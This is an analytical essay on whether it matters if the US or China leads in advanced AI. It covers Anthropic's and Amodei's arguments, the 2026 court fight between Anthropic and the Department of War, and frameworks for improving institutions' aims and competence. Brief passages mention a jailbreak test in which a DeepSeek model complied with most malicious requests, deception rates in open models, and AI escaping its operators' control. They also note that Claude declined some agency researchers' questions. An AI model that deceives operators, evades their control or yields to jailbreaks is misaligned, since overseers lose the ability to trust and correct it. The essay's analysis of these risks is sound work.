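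A lead in AI may also last. Each generation of systems can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead, and Amodei fears a "runaway advantage". Anthropic adds that a lab with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms, which let it get more out of every chip. A country without comparable AI could not keep up with the leader's drones or cyberattacks. Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect it either, since a very capable system might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

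The paper is more guarded about permanence than the essay. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If so, a country that fell behind in 2028 might catch up later, and it would matter less who was ahead at any one moment. Amodei concedes that even if no country could overpower the others, each autocracy could repress its own people. He hopes that a democratic coalition far enough ahead could limit such abuses, but he does not explain how it would do that inside China.

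The third step is about safety. Amodei admits that building AI carefully is in tension with staying ahead of authoritarian states. He proposes denying those states chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on taking more care. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. A six-week halt would use up about 6% to 12% of that lead. The paper also argues that Beijing is more likely to engage productively on safety when the United States is well ahead.

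However, a government has to be willing to use the buffer. Amodei writes that American policymakers have largely rejected the export controls and AI regulation that Anthropic has asked for. He wants a common legal framework to restrain the race among companies inside democracies. Without one, American companies could use up the whole lead competing with one another. This step therefore depends on the leading government having the aims and competence that supporters of the first view want to cultivate.

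The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot change the CCP's aims before the decisive years, though neither text states this outright. If outsiders could, reforming Beijing might work as well as staying ahead of it. Amodei comes closest to stating the premise when he says he cannot see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, since it is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a deal. But a government might refuse to slow down and still become less repressive. Amodei also treats autocracies as open to outside influence. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he hopes for an international taboo against the worst uses of AI.

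### Anthropic's evidence and its interest

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one it prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China cannot match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad. The second scenario makes it harder to say which state leads, because the country with the best model might still lose its advantage to one that made better use of a slightly worse model.

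The paper's most concrete evidence is about chips and safety practices. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek using a common jailbreaking technique to get round its safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

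Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question. It wants tighter controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. It also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI. These policies would hold back its Chinese rivals or widen the market for American companies, including Anthropic. Quartz read Amodei's essay as partly "a positioning statement" by a company in the race it was warning about.

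That is a reason to check the claims separately. The case that a shortage of chips constrains Chinese labs is fairly strong, because executives at those labs have said so, contradicting their government's line that the controls are futile. The 12-to-24-month lead is an interested party's projection, and it depends on Washington closing loopholes it has so far left open.

### How good would a Chinese-led future be?

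Most people who want the United States to lead assume that a future under the CCP would be bad. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tried to work out how bad it would be. OscarD, who is not American, began by asking whether they supported the United States only because they had American friends and a similar culture.

OscarD takes a broadly utilitarian approach, judging outcomes by how well people's lives go, and on that basis finds three common complaints less decisive than they seem. The first is the persecution of minorities, which is terrible now but would affect a small share of a future population of trillions. The second is censorship. Rulers repress speech because they fear losing power, so a party that AI made impossible to overthrow might tolerate more dissent. The third is economic stagnation, since AI might make central planning work much better than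 it has in the past.

OscarD doubts some of this, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and free speech that can never change anything may not be worth much. The argument about minorities is also uncomfortable, since they might be so few partly because the state had forcibly assimilated them. OscarD accepts that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake will find the picture considerably worse.

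The essay still favours an American lead, mainly because of moral pluralism. OscarD thinks the best futures will need a lot of moral discovery, as when past societies began to take the interests of women, peasants and ethnic minorities seriously. Liberal societies seem better at this than a state where one or a few party leaders hold nearly all the power. Taiwan shares much of China's heritage but is far more pluralistic, so OscarD blames China's system of government more than its culture. Under the CCP most people might live fairly well, but humanity would miss most of what it could have achieved, which would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever reverse it.

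The other reason is safety. OscarD thinks fewer people in China have a deep understanding of the danger from misaligned AI. And because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. An American lead could be wide enough to allow a slowdown, though OscarD is unsure the United States would use it that way. China might avoid competition among its own developers if the government had brought them all under central control, but OscarD gives this less weight. OscarD thinks the effect of a lead on the risk of war is too unclear to judge.

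Much of this rests on impressions of whole societies, and such impressions easily conflict. In the comments, one reader was tempted to prefer a Chinese-led future, partly because they thought belief in eternal divine punishment was more common in the West. A researcher replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment. The researcher warned that online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable. Citizens' beliefs may also have little influence on a government they cannot vote out.

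### A party that wants to keep power

An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 argues that if the CCP cares above all about staying in power, it should be very afraid of an AI system nobody controls. Such a system would be like a country of geniuses inside China's borders, and the party would see it as an invasion. By this reasoning, the more obsessed with control one thinks the party is, the more one can trust it to guard against this danger. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese dissident similarly guessed that a party so focused on power might be the first to invest seriously in the problem.

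The June essay offers some evidence that Beijing is willing to put other goals ahead of AI progress. China has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington lifted its ban on selling them. The Chinese government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI, which makes the technology less profitable to adopt. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with another $56 billion, the highest estimate of Chinese government funding the author could find, China's total is only about a quarter of the American figure.

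None of this shows that the party fears losing control of AI. It may have refused the chips to protect China's own chipmakers, and the rulings may reflect worry about unemployment. The author suggests that Beijing may expect advanced AI to take longer. Anthropic's paper also describes Chinese companies training models on smuggled chips and in foreign data centres, and a national campaign to spread AI through the economy. A government doing all this is hardly holding back out of caution. But the evidence does show that Beijing will accept a slower AI industry to get something it wants more, so it might accept one if it came to see uncontrolled AI as a threat to its rule.

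The author doubts whether the party would notice a problem in time. Officials who monitor AI companies might ignore it or hide it, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, because nobody wants to report bad news. China has punished people for speaking publicly about real dangers. A worried engineer there would therefore have to warn superiors in private and hope they listened, while an American engineer could go to the press.

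People also disagree about how safe Chinese models are. Some critics worry that training models to repeat official falsehoods will make them better at deception. The author has found no support for this so far. In one comparison of open models, China's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI scored about 47% and 59%. Those were the only American models in the comparison, so it provides little evidence about the strongest American systems. The author agrees that American labs do better at testing for dangers and reporting them.

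Even if the argument from self-interest is right, it applies only to loss of control. The same desire to hold on to power makes misuse more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how hard AI is to control. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lead would cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but triple the chance of serious misuse if control holds.

| How hard AI is to control | Leading state | Loss of control | Misuse, if control holds | Chance of either |
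|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | United States | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Fairly easy | China | 3% | 15% | 18% |
| Very hard | United States | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Very hard | China | 45% | 15% | 53% |

An American lead is much safer when AI is fairly easy to control. When control is very hard, a Chinese lead is safer, because the AI has often escaped before anyone can misuse it and misuse therefore matters less. But this result depends on the assumption that a Chinese lead makes losing control less likely, and OscarD expects a Chinese lead to make it more likely.

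As a citizen of an American ally, the June author would probably still prefer the United States to win if AI turns out to be controllable, but they doubt that a Chinese victory would be much worse. They don't expect China to win anyway, because it is so far behind in chips. They also suspect that Chinese labs keep up mainly by copying American models. If so, it makes little sense for American companies to cite China as a reason to move fast, since slowing down would slow Chinese labs too.

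### It could happen in a democracy

Several commenters on the June essay objected that an American lead would put AI in the hands of whoever governed the United States at the time. That person would have spent a career seeking power and might use AI to keep it.

Amodei largely accepts the point. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of worries, and AI companies fourth. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own people, but because AI tools need so few operators, leaders might get around those safeguards. He adds that some democracies are already letting them erode. The argument about human enforcers therefore applies to a president as well as to a party secretary, though American institutions still offer more ways to resist.

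He wants democracies to adopt firm limits while those institutions work. He thinks they should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own citizens. He argues that existing law may not be enough, because the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in a public place, and AI could infer citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

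Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He recommends extreme care with them, and oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. He fears most that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

These limits mainly protect a country's own citizens. The forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* raises the question of what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. Someone in Brazil or Nigeria cannot vote in American elections, so for people outside both countries, the comparison depends more on how each government treats foreigners. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic says much about that.

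### The dispute with the Department of War

Within weeks of the essay, the US government tested some of these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, was using the model.

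In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly. On the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

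The Department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company having a say over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves such control. This is a serious argument in a democracy, where voters choose the government but not Anthropic's chief executive. But it assumes that the law already forbids the worst uses, which Amodei disputes.

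The courts have so far disagreed. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond the statute it relied on. Officials had justified their actions in a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. The judge did not believe they feared sabotage, because they had just threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and kept negotiating with it afterwards.

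In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic under another law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers risks from "any person" and so requires no hostile intent. The majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

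In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

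Both sides of the argument about democracies can find support in this case. A company defied the president, sued his administration and won a permanent injunction against the broadest penalties. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, then backed its request for a rehearing. A Chinese company that defied its defence ministry would have much less reason to expect a court victory or public support from former officials.

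But the limits proved weak. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised these concerns. One supplier's contract restrictions cannot stop a government from buying elsewhere, and the 17 officials warned that companies will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any that the Department dislikes can lead to a designation. Congress will probably have to write Amodei's limits into law for them to bind a future president. The dispute did not show that the government was planning mass surveillance.

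### Where this view agrees with the first

People who want the United States to lead care which state leads because they expect the American and Chinese governments to use the lead for different ends. If both governments considered the same people's interests and accepted the same restraints, there would be little reason to prefer either. In the weighted sum, the case for backing one state depends on how much the risk differs between them, and that difference shrinks if the worse government improves or the better one declines.

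A government's aims may also change before it leads. Anthropic's scenarios are set in 2028, when Americans will elect a president who takes office in January 2029. Anyone who works now to widen the American lead is therefore helping a government whose leaders haven't been chosen yet. China's leaders could change too. Taiwan's democracy is evidence that Chinese culture doesn't prevent democracy, but the mainland may not change in time.

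A state's aims can also change after it takes the lead. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by. Widening the lead does not reduce that danger, so by his own argument he has reason to care about the quality of American government.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people can do in the next few years. Amodei thinks chip controls can hold China back for a few years at most, after which it will make its own chips. But the controls already exist, and nobody has an equally concrete plan for giving the CCP more inclusive aims. That favours working on the lead in dealing with China. In the United States, voters, courts and Congress can still change the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and influence whether the government uses any of its lead to improve safety.

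## Competence without good aims can do harm

Karnofsky wanted "Country X" to have more inclusive values as well as more thoughtful decision-makers. A reform that improves only the decision-making may make things worse, because a government that wants to crush its opponents will use better analysis to do it.

Effective altruists ran into this problem when they tried to define their field. The definition from Moss and colleagues included agreement with the movement's values as well as technical quality, and a large majority of the 43 survey respondents who commented on it disliked the requirement about values. Their most common worry was that it would make outsiders suspicious. Several thought reformers should instead help institutions pursue their own preferences. Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, concluded that people were using one name for two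 kinds of work. She was a visiting fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and warned readers that she had never done serious work in the field.

*Value-neutral improvement* helps institutions make better decisions without changing their aims or selecting which institutions to help based on their aims. Publishing a better forecasting method for anyone to use is an example. *Value-oriented improvement* changes an institution's aims, or improves decisions only where the aims are already good. A reformer might persuade a finance ministry to consider the interests of people not yet born, or train staff only at agencies that already protect the public.

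### How aims and decision quality multiply

Lizka V's case for keeping the two apart rests on a formula, which she offers as very rough:

Benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how well an institution's aims fit the public good, and it can be negative. If the other factors, such as the institution's power, are held at 1, raising decision quality from 0.4 to 0.6 leads a government with positive value-alignment to do more good and one with negative value-alignment to do more harm.

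| Value-alignment | Benefit at quality 0.4 | Benefit at quality 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

If a training programme reaches both governments and they are equally powerful, the good and the harm cancel out. If the government with bad aims is three times as powerful, the programme does 0.3 of harm and 0.1 of good. Value-neutral work therefore helps only if the institutions that take it up have good aims on average, with more weight given to the powerful ones and to those that improve most. A commenter on the post illustrated the importance of power with Denmark, whose government may well make better decisions than the American one but whose decisions matter much less.

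Improving a government's aims is safer than improving its competence. Moving the worse government's alignment from −0.5 to −0.3 reduces the harm it does at either level of quality, and more so when the government is competent. Lizka V found one exception, an organisation so inept that it achieves the opposite of what it wants. An animal welfare group that puts the public off whatever it campaigns for would do more damage if it took up a more important cause. She guesses that such groups are rare or short-lived.

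She thinks it plausible that most institutions do more good than harm, since each exists to benefit somebody and few prioritize hurting people. Many also add to economic growth while pursuing private aims. But a few very harmful ones could outweigh all the rest, and she says she has seen no analysis that rules this out. Even a good average over thousands of institutions isn't very reassuring about advanced AI, because only a handful of governments are likely to make the decisive choices.

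Better decisions also help an institution outlast its rivals, so reform could change which state leads. The commenter Lizka V thought this effect might be enormous, but so hard to predict that an estimate could get even its sign wrong. Lizka V added that institutions with fewer scruples have more options, which may help them gain power.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

A year earlier, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) had proposed a similar scheme for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*. It covers any actor, from one person to a government. *Benevolence* is how well the actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. *Intelligence* is the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help the actor make and carry out plans in line with those values. *Power*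 is everything else that helps it carry out its plans, such as wealth, political influence or physical force. The three correspond closely to institutional values, decision quality and power, except that benevolence measures values against one particular standard.

They illustrate the scheme with a group of people on an island that has a lush forest and a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to get everyone to the forest. Intelligence includes knowing where the forest is and how to reach it, and power includes the food and strength to make the journey. If the leader has mistaken the lava for the forest, the group needs a better map, because more food will only help it reach the lava.

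This is why MichaelA and JustinShovelain think increasing benevolence is most reliably good, followed by intelligence and then power. More intelligence can lead a well-meaning actor to drop a bad plan, but more power mostly speeds up whatever plan the actor already has. The ranking assumes that all three are equally easy to change. One reader suspected that benevolence was the hardest to change, and MichaelA replied that it depended on the component. He guessed, for instance, that teaching someone specific facts about the largest risks was easier than making them a better critical thinker.

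They argue that making an actor more intelligent does harm if the actor's benevolence is below some threshold. In their examples about policymakers, the effect depends on the details. Telling policymakers about emerging technologies may be good if those policymakers want to benefit all countries and generations, but bad if they are somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted. Helping people with good aims into office may also be bad if they believe those aims require the fastest possible technological progress.

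Taken literally, the example about nationalistic policymakers would rule out advising almost any government, since officials in Washington, Beijing and nearly everywhere else put their own citizens first. But MichaelA and JustinShovelain add that the threshold depends on the kind of knowledge. A merely self-interested military might safely learn about global priorities research, which compares the importance of the world's problems, but teaching it more biotechnology would be unsafe.

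Carl Shulman, commenting on their post, suggested looking at the tool as well as the person who receives it. Strict standards for reproducible science bring prestige to researchers with real results and also make it hard to use that prestige to push pseudoscience. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections and also pushes them towards what the public will approve. A reformer who cannot judge a government's aims could still favour such tools. Lizka V likewise wanted general-purpose tools to be easier to use for the common good than against it.

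### Does competence improve aims?

Defenders of value-neutral work have several replies, including that a more competent institution may come to see that its plans are misguided. This is a good argument about plans, such as a race started because of a mistake about a rival's progress, but a weaker one about aims. Lizka V saw no clear reason why better technique would improve aims, and compared the question to the orthogonality thesis in AI, the idea that more intelligent systems won't necessarily converge on similar goals. The essay *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* identifies malevolence and ideological fanaticism as causes of bad values that might survive even prolonged thought.

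Another reply is that institutions often don't act on the aims they state. A private American health insurer may say it exists to keep patients well while it exploits them to enrich its owners and managers. If a reformer makes the company serve its patients, it is unclear whether its decision quality or its aims have improved. Lizka V answered that she meant the aims an institution really acts on, so this would count as better aims. By that definition, much reform that looks technical is value-oriented. An audit that stops officials from diverting a safety agency's budget changes what the agency works for, even without any argument about ethics. Reformers still have the difficult task of finding out what an institution's real aims are.

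Voting reform is a similar case. Lizka V classed campaigns for approval voting as mostly value-neutral, because the campaigners don't try to change what voters want. A commenter with experience of UK policy disagreed, arguing that aligning elected officials' incentives with the population's itself improves aims. That seems right for a government whose leaders serve themselves at the voters' expense. But the government's aims can then be only as good as the voters' values, and Lizka V pointed out that voters may be too nationalistic or give no weight to future people. A US government that represented Americans perfectly would still have little reason to count harm to Brazilians. In China, where citizens cannot vote the party out, a better way of counting votes would not change the party's incentives.

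Well-meaning institutions may adopt better tools first. Lizka V doubted this because she knew of harmful institutions that were efficient and technologically advanced, and well-meaning ones that were slow to change. The commenter who mentioned Denmark thought she had dismissed the idea too quickly, arguing that professional networks are so separate that a tool open to everyone may spread mainly among well-intentioned people. The commenter believed this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. This could hold for a specialist tool with few users, but a government that wanted the tool badly enough could still get it.

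If none of these replies works, value-neutral reform may have no special connection with safety. Another commenter argued that when the institutions are neutral or slightly harmful for the long-term future, improving their decisions in general has roughly the same effect as faster economic growth or technological progress. Everyone gets better at whatever they were already trying to do, which is often good but would speed up dangerous projects along with useful ones.

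Broad work on decision quality now often means building AI tools. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) argues that tools for thinking clearly and coordinating could leave humanity much better prepared for advanced AI if they spread quickly enough. Qureshi suggests that a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people should work on them for now, but admits that nobody is sure which work would be most useful and that getting involved could do harm. If the multiplication argument is right, much of the harm would depend on who used the tools and for what.

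### Dangers that a selfish government would want to prevent

The product formula gives each government a single number for its aims, but a government can have good aims about one danger and bad aims about another. Researchers commonly classify the dangers separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes earlier schemes that distinguish misuse or bad actors from loss of control or rogue AI.

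Loss of control would hurt every ruler, including a completely selfish one. The claim that the Chinese Communist Party would guard against uncontrolled AI to keep power rests on this reasoning. But whether self-interest makes a ruler cautious depends on how likely they think loss of control is. Suppose a ruler values everything they have at 100 units, would gain 10 more from a risky AI project if the AI stayed under control, and would lose all 100 if it escaped. Advisers put the chance of escape at 2%, which makes the project look worth 7.8 units on average. The real chance is 20%, so the ruler should expect to lose 12 units. Accurate information would be enough to stop this ruler from pursuing the project, even though they care about nobody else.

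The same ruler would go ahead if the real chance were 5%. The project would then have an average value of 4.5 units to the ruler, while everyone else would share the danger and get little in return. This ruler's break-even point is about 9%. Better information could also increase the danger if the advisers had been exaggerating the risk and the ruler had held back because of it. Competence in a selfish government therefore protects people best against the largest risks, and better aims are needed for the smaller ones.

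Repression is different because the ruler gains from it. A secret police force that gets better at identifying protest organisers does more harm. Competence has a mixed effect on conquest, since a competent aggressor will avoid wars it would lose but start more of those it can win. Advanced AI may increase the number of wars it can win.

In the formula, such a government might have an alignment of +0.5 on loss of control and −0.5 on repression. Raising its decision quality from 0.4 to 0.6 in every area then improves the result on loss of control by 0.1 but worsens the result on repression by 0.1, so there is no overall gain. Raising decision quality only in testing and containing AI systems brings the improvement without the added repression.

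### The same advice for every government

A reformer can therefore offer some kinds of help to every government, but should choose carefully which governments receive other kinds. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Help offered | Value against loss of control | Value for repression or conquest | Offer it to every government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that a type of AI system has escaped control | High | Low | Yes |
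| Methods for checking that data centres obey a treaty | High | Low | Yes |
| Tests for whether a model deceives its operators | High | Some | Probably |
| General forecasting and planning methods | Some | Some | Only if its aims are good enough |
| Systems for identifying people in camera footage | None | High | No |

A government could use the same tests for deception to catch a model that was planning to escape or to make sure that no model would refuse to help with a coup. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about movements that combine total certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means, makes the general point that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". The essay argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from AI that nobody controls.

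A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on that judgement. If safety advice cut a repressive state's chance of losing control from 20% to 10%, and serious misuse followed 30% of the time when the state kept control, the chance of misuse would rise from 24% to 27% because the state would keep control more often. The chance of either disaster would still fall from 44% to 37%, so sharing the advice would clearly be right if the two were equally bad. It would be wrong only if misuse were more than about three and a third times as bad as loss of control. Someone who most fears endless, deliberate cruelty might accept that ratio, but most people who mainly fear extinction would not.

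Reformers can also choose which parts of a government to help. A commenter on Lizka V's post observed that a government is made up of many smaller institutions, which makes it easier to pick the ones that matter. A foreign expert could help a Chinese body that sets technical safety standards and refuse to work with the security agencies in Xinjiang. The same expert could help the American institute that tests AI models without helping the government monitor American citizens. The separation is imperfect in both countries because agencies can share what they learn.

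In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Lizka Vaintrob (2025), who also writes as Lizka V, urges the US federal government to start using advanced AI steadily now, so that it can respond to crises, keep democratic oversight on pace with the companies, and avoid a rushed adoption later. In the terms of her earlier post, strengthening the government this way is value-oriented only if its aims are good enough. She acknowledges that whoever controls the government's AI systems might subvert democratic processes, that agencies might deploy unsafe systems, and that other countries might speed up in response.

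Her figures also show why it matters which agencies get help. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, and she pays somewhat more attention to civilian agencies because they were adopting AI especially slowly. Helping those agencies test models and monitor export controls would improve decisions where the US government's interests are closest to everyone's. A general push for adoption could strengthen the armed forces most, and their dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons has already raised doubts about the limits on how they use AI.

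### Keeping malevolent people out of power

A government's aims depend partly on who runs it. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that almost every moral view supports keeping malevolent people out of power. They call people malevolent if they have clearly elevated levels of at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism.

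They think the most dangerous of these people are the competent ones. A common checklist for psychopathy measures cruelty and manipulation separately from impulsiveness. Impulsive psychopaths tend to end up in prison, where researchers do most of their studies. Someone equally cruel but with good self-control may never be diagnosed or convicted, and can reach a high position. Ability makes bad aims more harmful in individuals, much as it does in governments.

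Such a leader's self-interest would also be less likely to protect everyone from loss of control. Psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking, so Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people running an AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Malevolent leaders would probably also be more willing to make threats, which makes conflicts harder to settle. If they kept control of the AI, they might use it to rule permanently.

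The historical evidence is only suggestive. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed malevolent traits and caused some of the worst atrocities on record, while Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew seemed more benevolent and used great power comparatively well. But historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in disaster, and political instability or extreme ideology might explain much of the harm. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to these broader risks "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in the connection.

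Althaus and Baumann's most distinctive proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot cheat. People can easily lie on questionnaires, and a manipulative candidate may have charmed the former colleagues whom interviewers would consult. Brain imaging might eventually do better, with a lot of scientific progress. Candidates for high office could then go through something like the checks for a top-secret security clearance. They admit that governments might use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that any imperfect test will wrongly identify some people as malevolent.

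Those errors could be very common. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent and a test correctly classifies 90% of each group, it will catch 18 of the 20 but also flag 98 of the others, so only about one in six of the people flagged would be malevolent. A positive result could justify a closer look at a candidate, but not a ban. A party leadership or a president who controlled the test would also have a strong incentive to misuse it.

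Political safeguards don't require anyone to identify the dangerous person. Althaus and Baumann expect political instability, especially revolutions, to help malevolent people rise, and they think democracies probably select better leaders. They favour less combative politics and note that checks and balances already provide some protection. Such limits also restrain an ordinary leader who becomes ruthless in office, whom no earlier test would have caught.

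*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some support to the case for democracy. It attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. Its authors say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of the classifications.

A reader from Indonesia objected that the United States had encouraged and supported the anti-communist killings there in 1965 and 1966, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. American elections and courts did not protect the victims. Althaus, who co-wrote the essay, accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and a failure to live up to liberal principles. He also agreed with another commenter who warned liberals against thinking themselves safe from error.

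## Rivalry and short time leave general reform little effect

Critics doubt that general reform will do much about advanced AI, though many of them want better governments. Some argue that a government with good aims and competent officials can still act much as a worse one would, because a rival leaves it little choice. Others argue that institutions change more slowly than the technology, so reform can come too late.

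### Why competition might override values

Dafoe began his academic career by asking who, if anyone, controls technological change. Critics of the idea that technology drives history often say that a new technology only opens a door. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, after joining Google DeepMind as director of frontier safety and governance, Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, he argued, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

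This can happen without constant war. Leaders can imagine losing a war or a market and change course beforehand, just as aircraft designers can test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another.

Dafoe's clearest case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and over roughly 200 years Japan lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships. A 15-year revolution followed, and the new rulers set out to learn everything they could from the West. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, pointed out that Japan could do without guns for so long only because it was an island and hard to invade. Dafoe also mentions Britain's local power plants, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited British ideas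 of democracy. Britain kept them until war made them too costly, then moved towards a national grid.

In both cases a country's values shaped its technology for as long as competition with other countries allowed. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and Dafoe chose Japan because most others are less clear-cut. Wiblin also doubted that a country with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, such as Britain today, makes many decisions out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot. He thinks that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics, which fits the way American leaders now talk about China and AI.

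He also argues that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because the system may counteract a push in one direction, sometimes with equal force. The economies of Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the Second World War. If governments are like this, reformers who improve the quality of decisions may only bring forward changes that rivalry would have forced anyway, because competition already rewards a government for learning the facts and acting on them. Competition does not similarly reward the other part of the proposal, which is for governments to consider foreigners and future generations.

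Dafoe doesn't conclude that individuals are powerless, and he joined DeepMind partly to advise its leaders. But he wants people to put their effort where the surrounding system won't cancel it out.

### How much caution a race allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

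Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. By going just below it, the follower wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

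s − d > s(1 − e)

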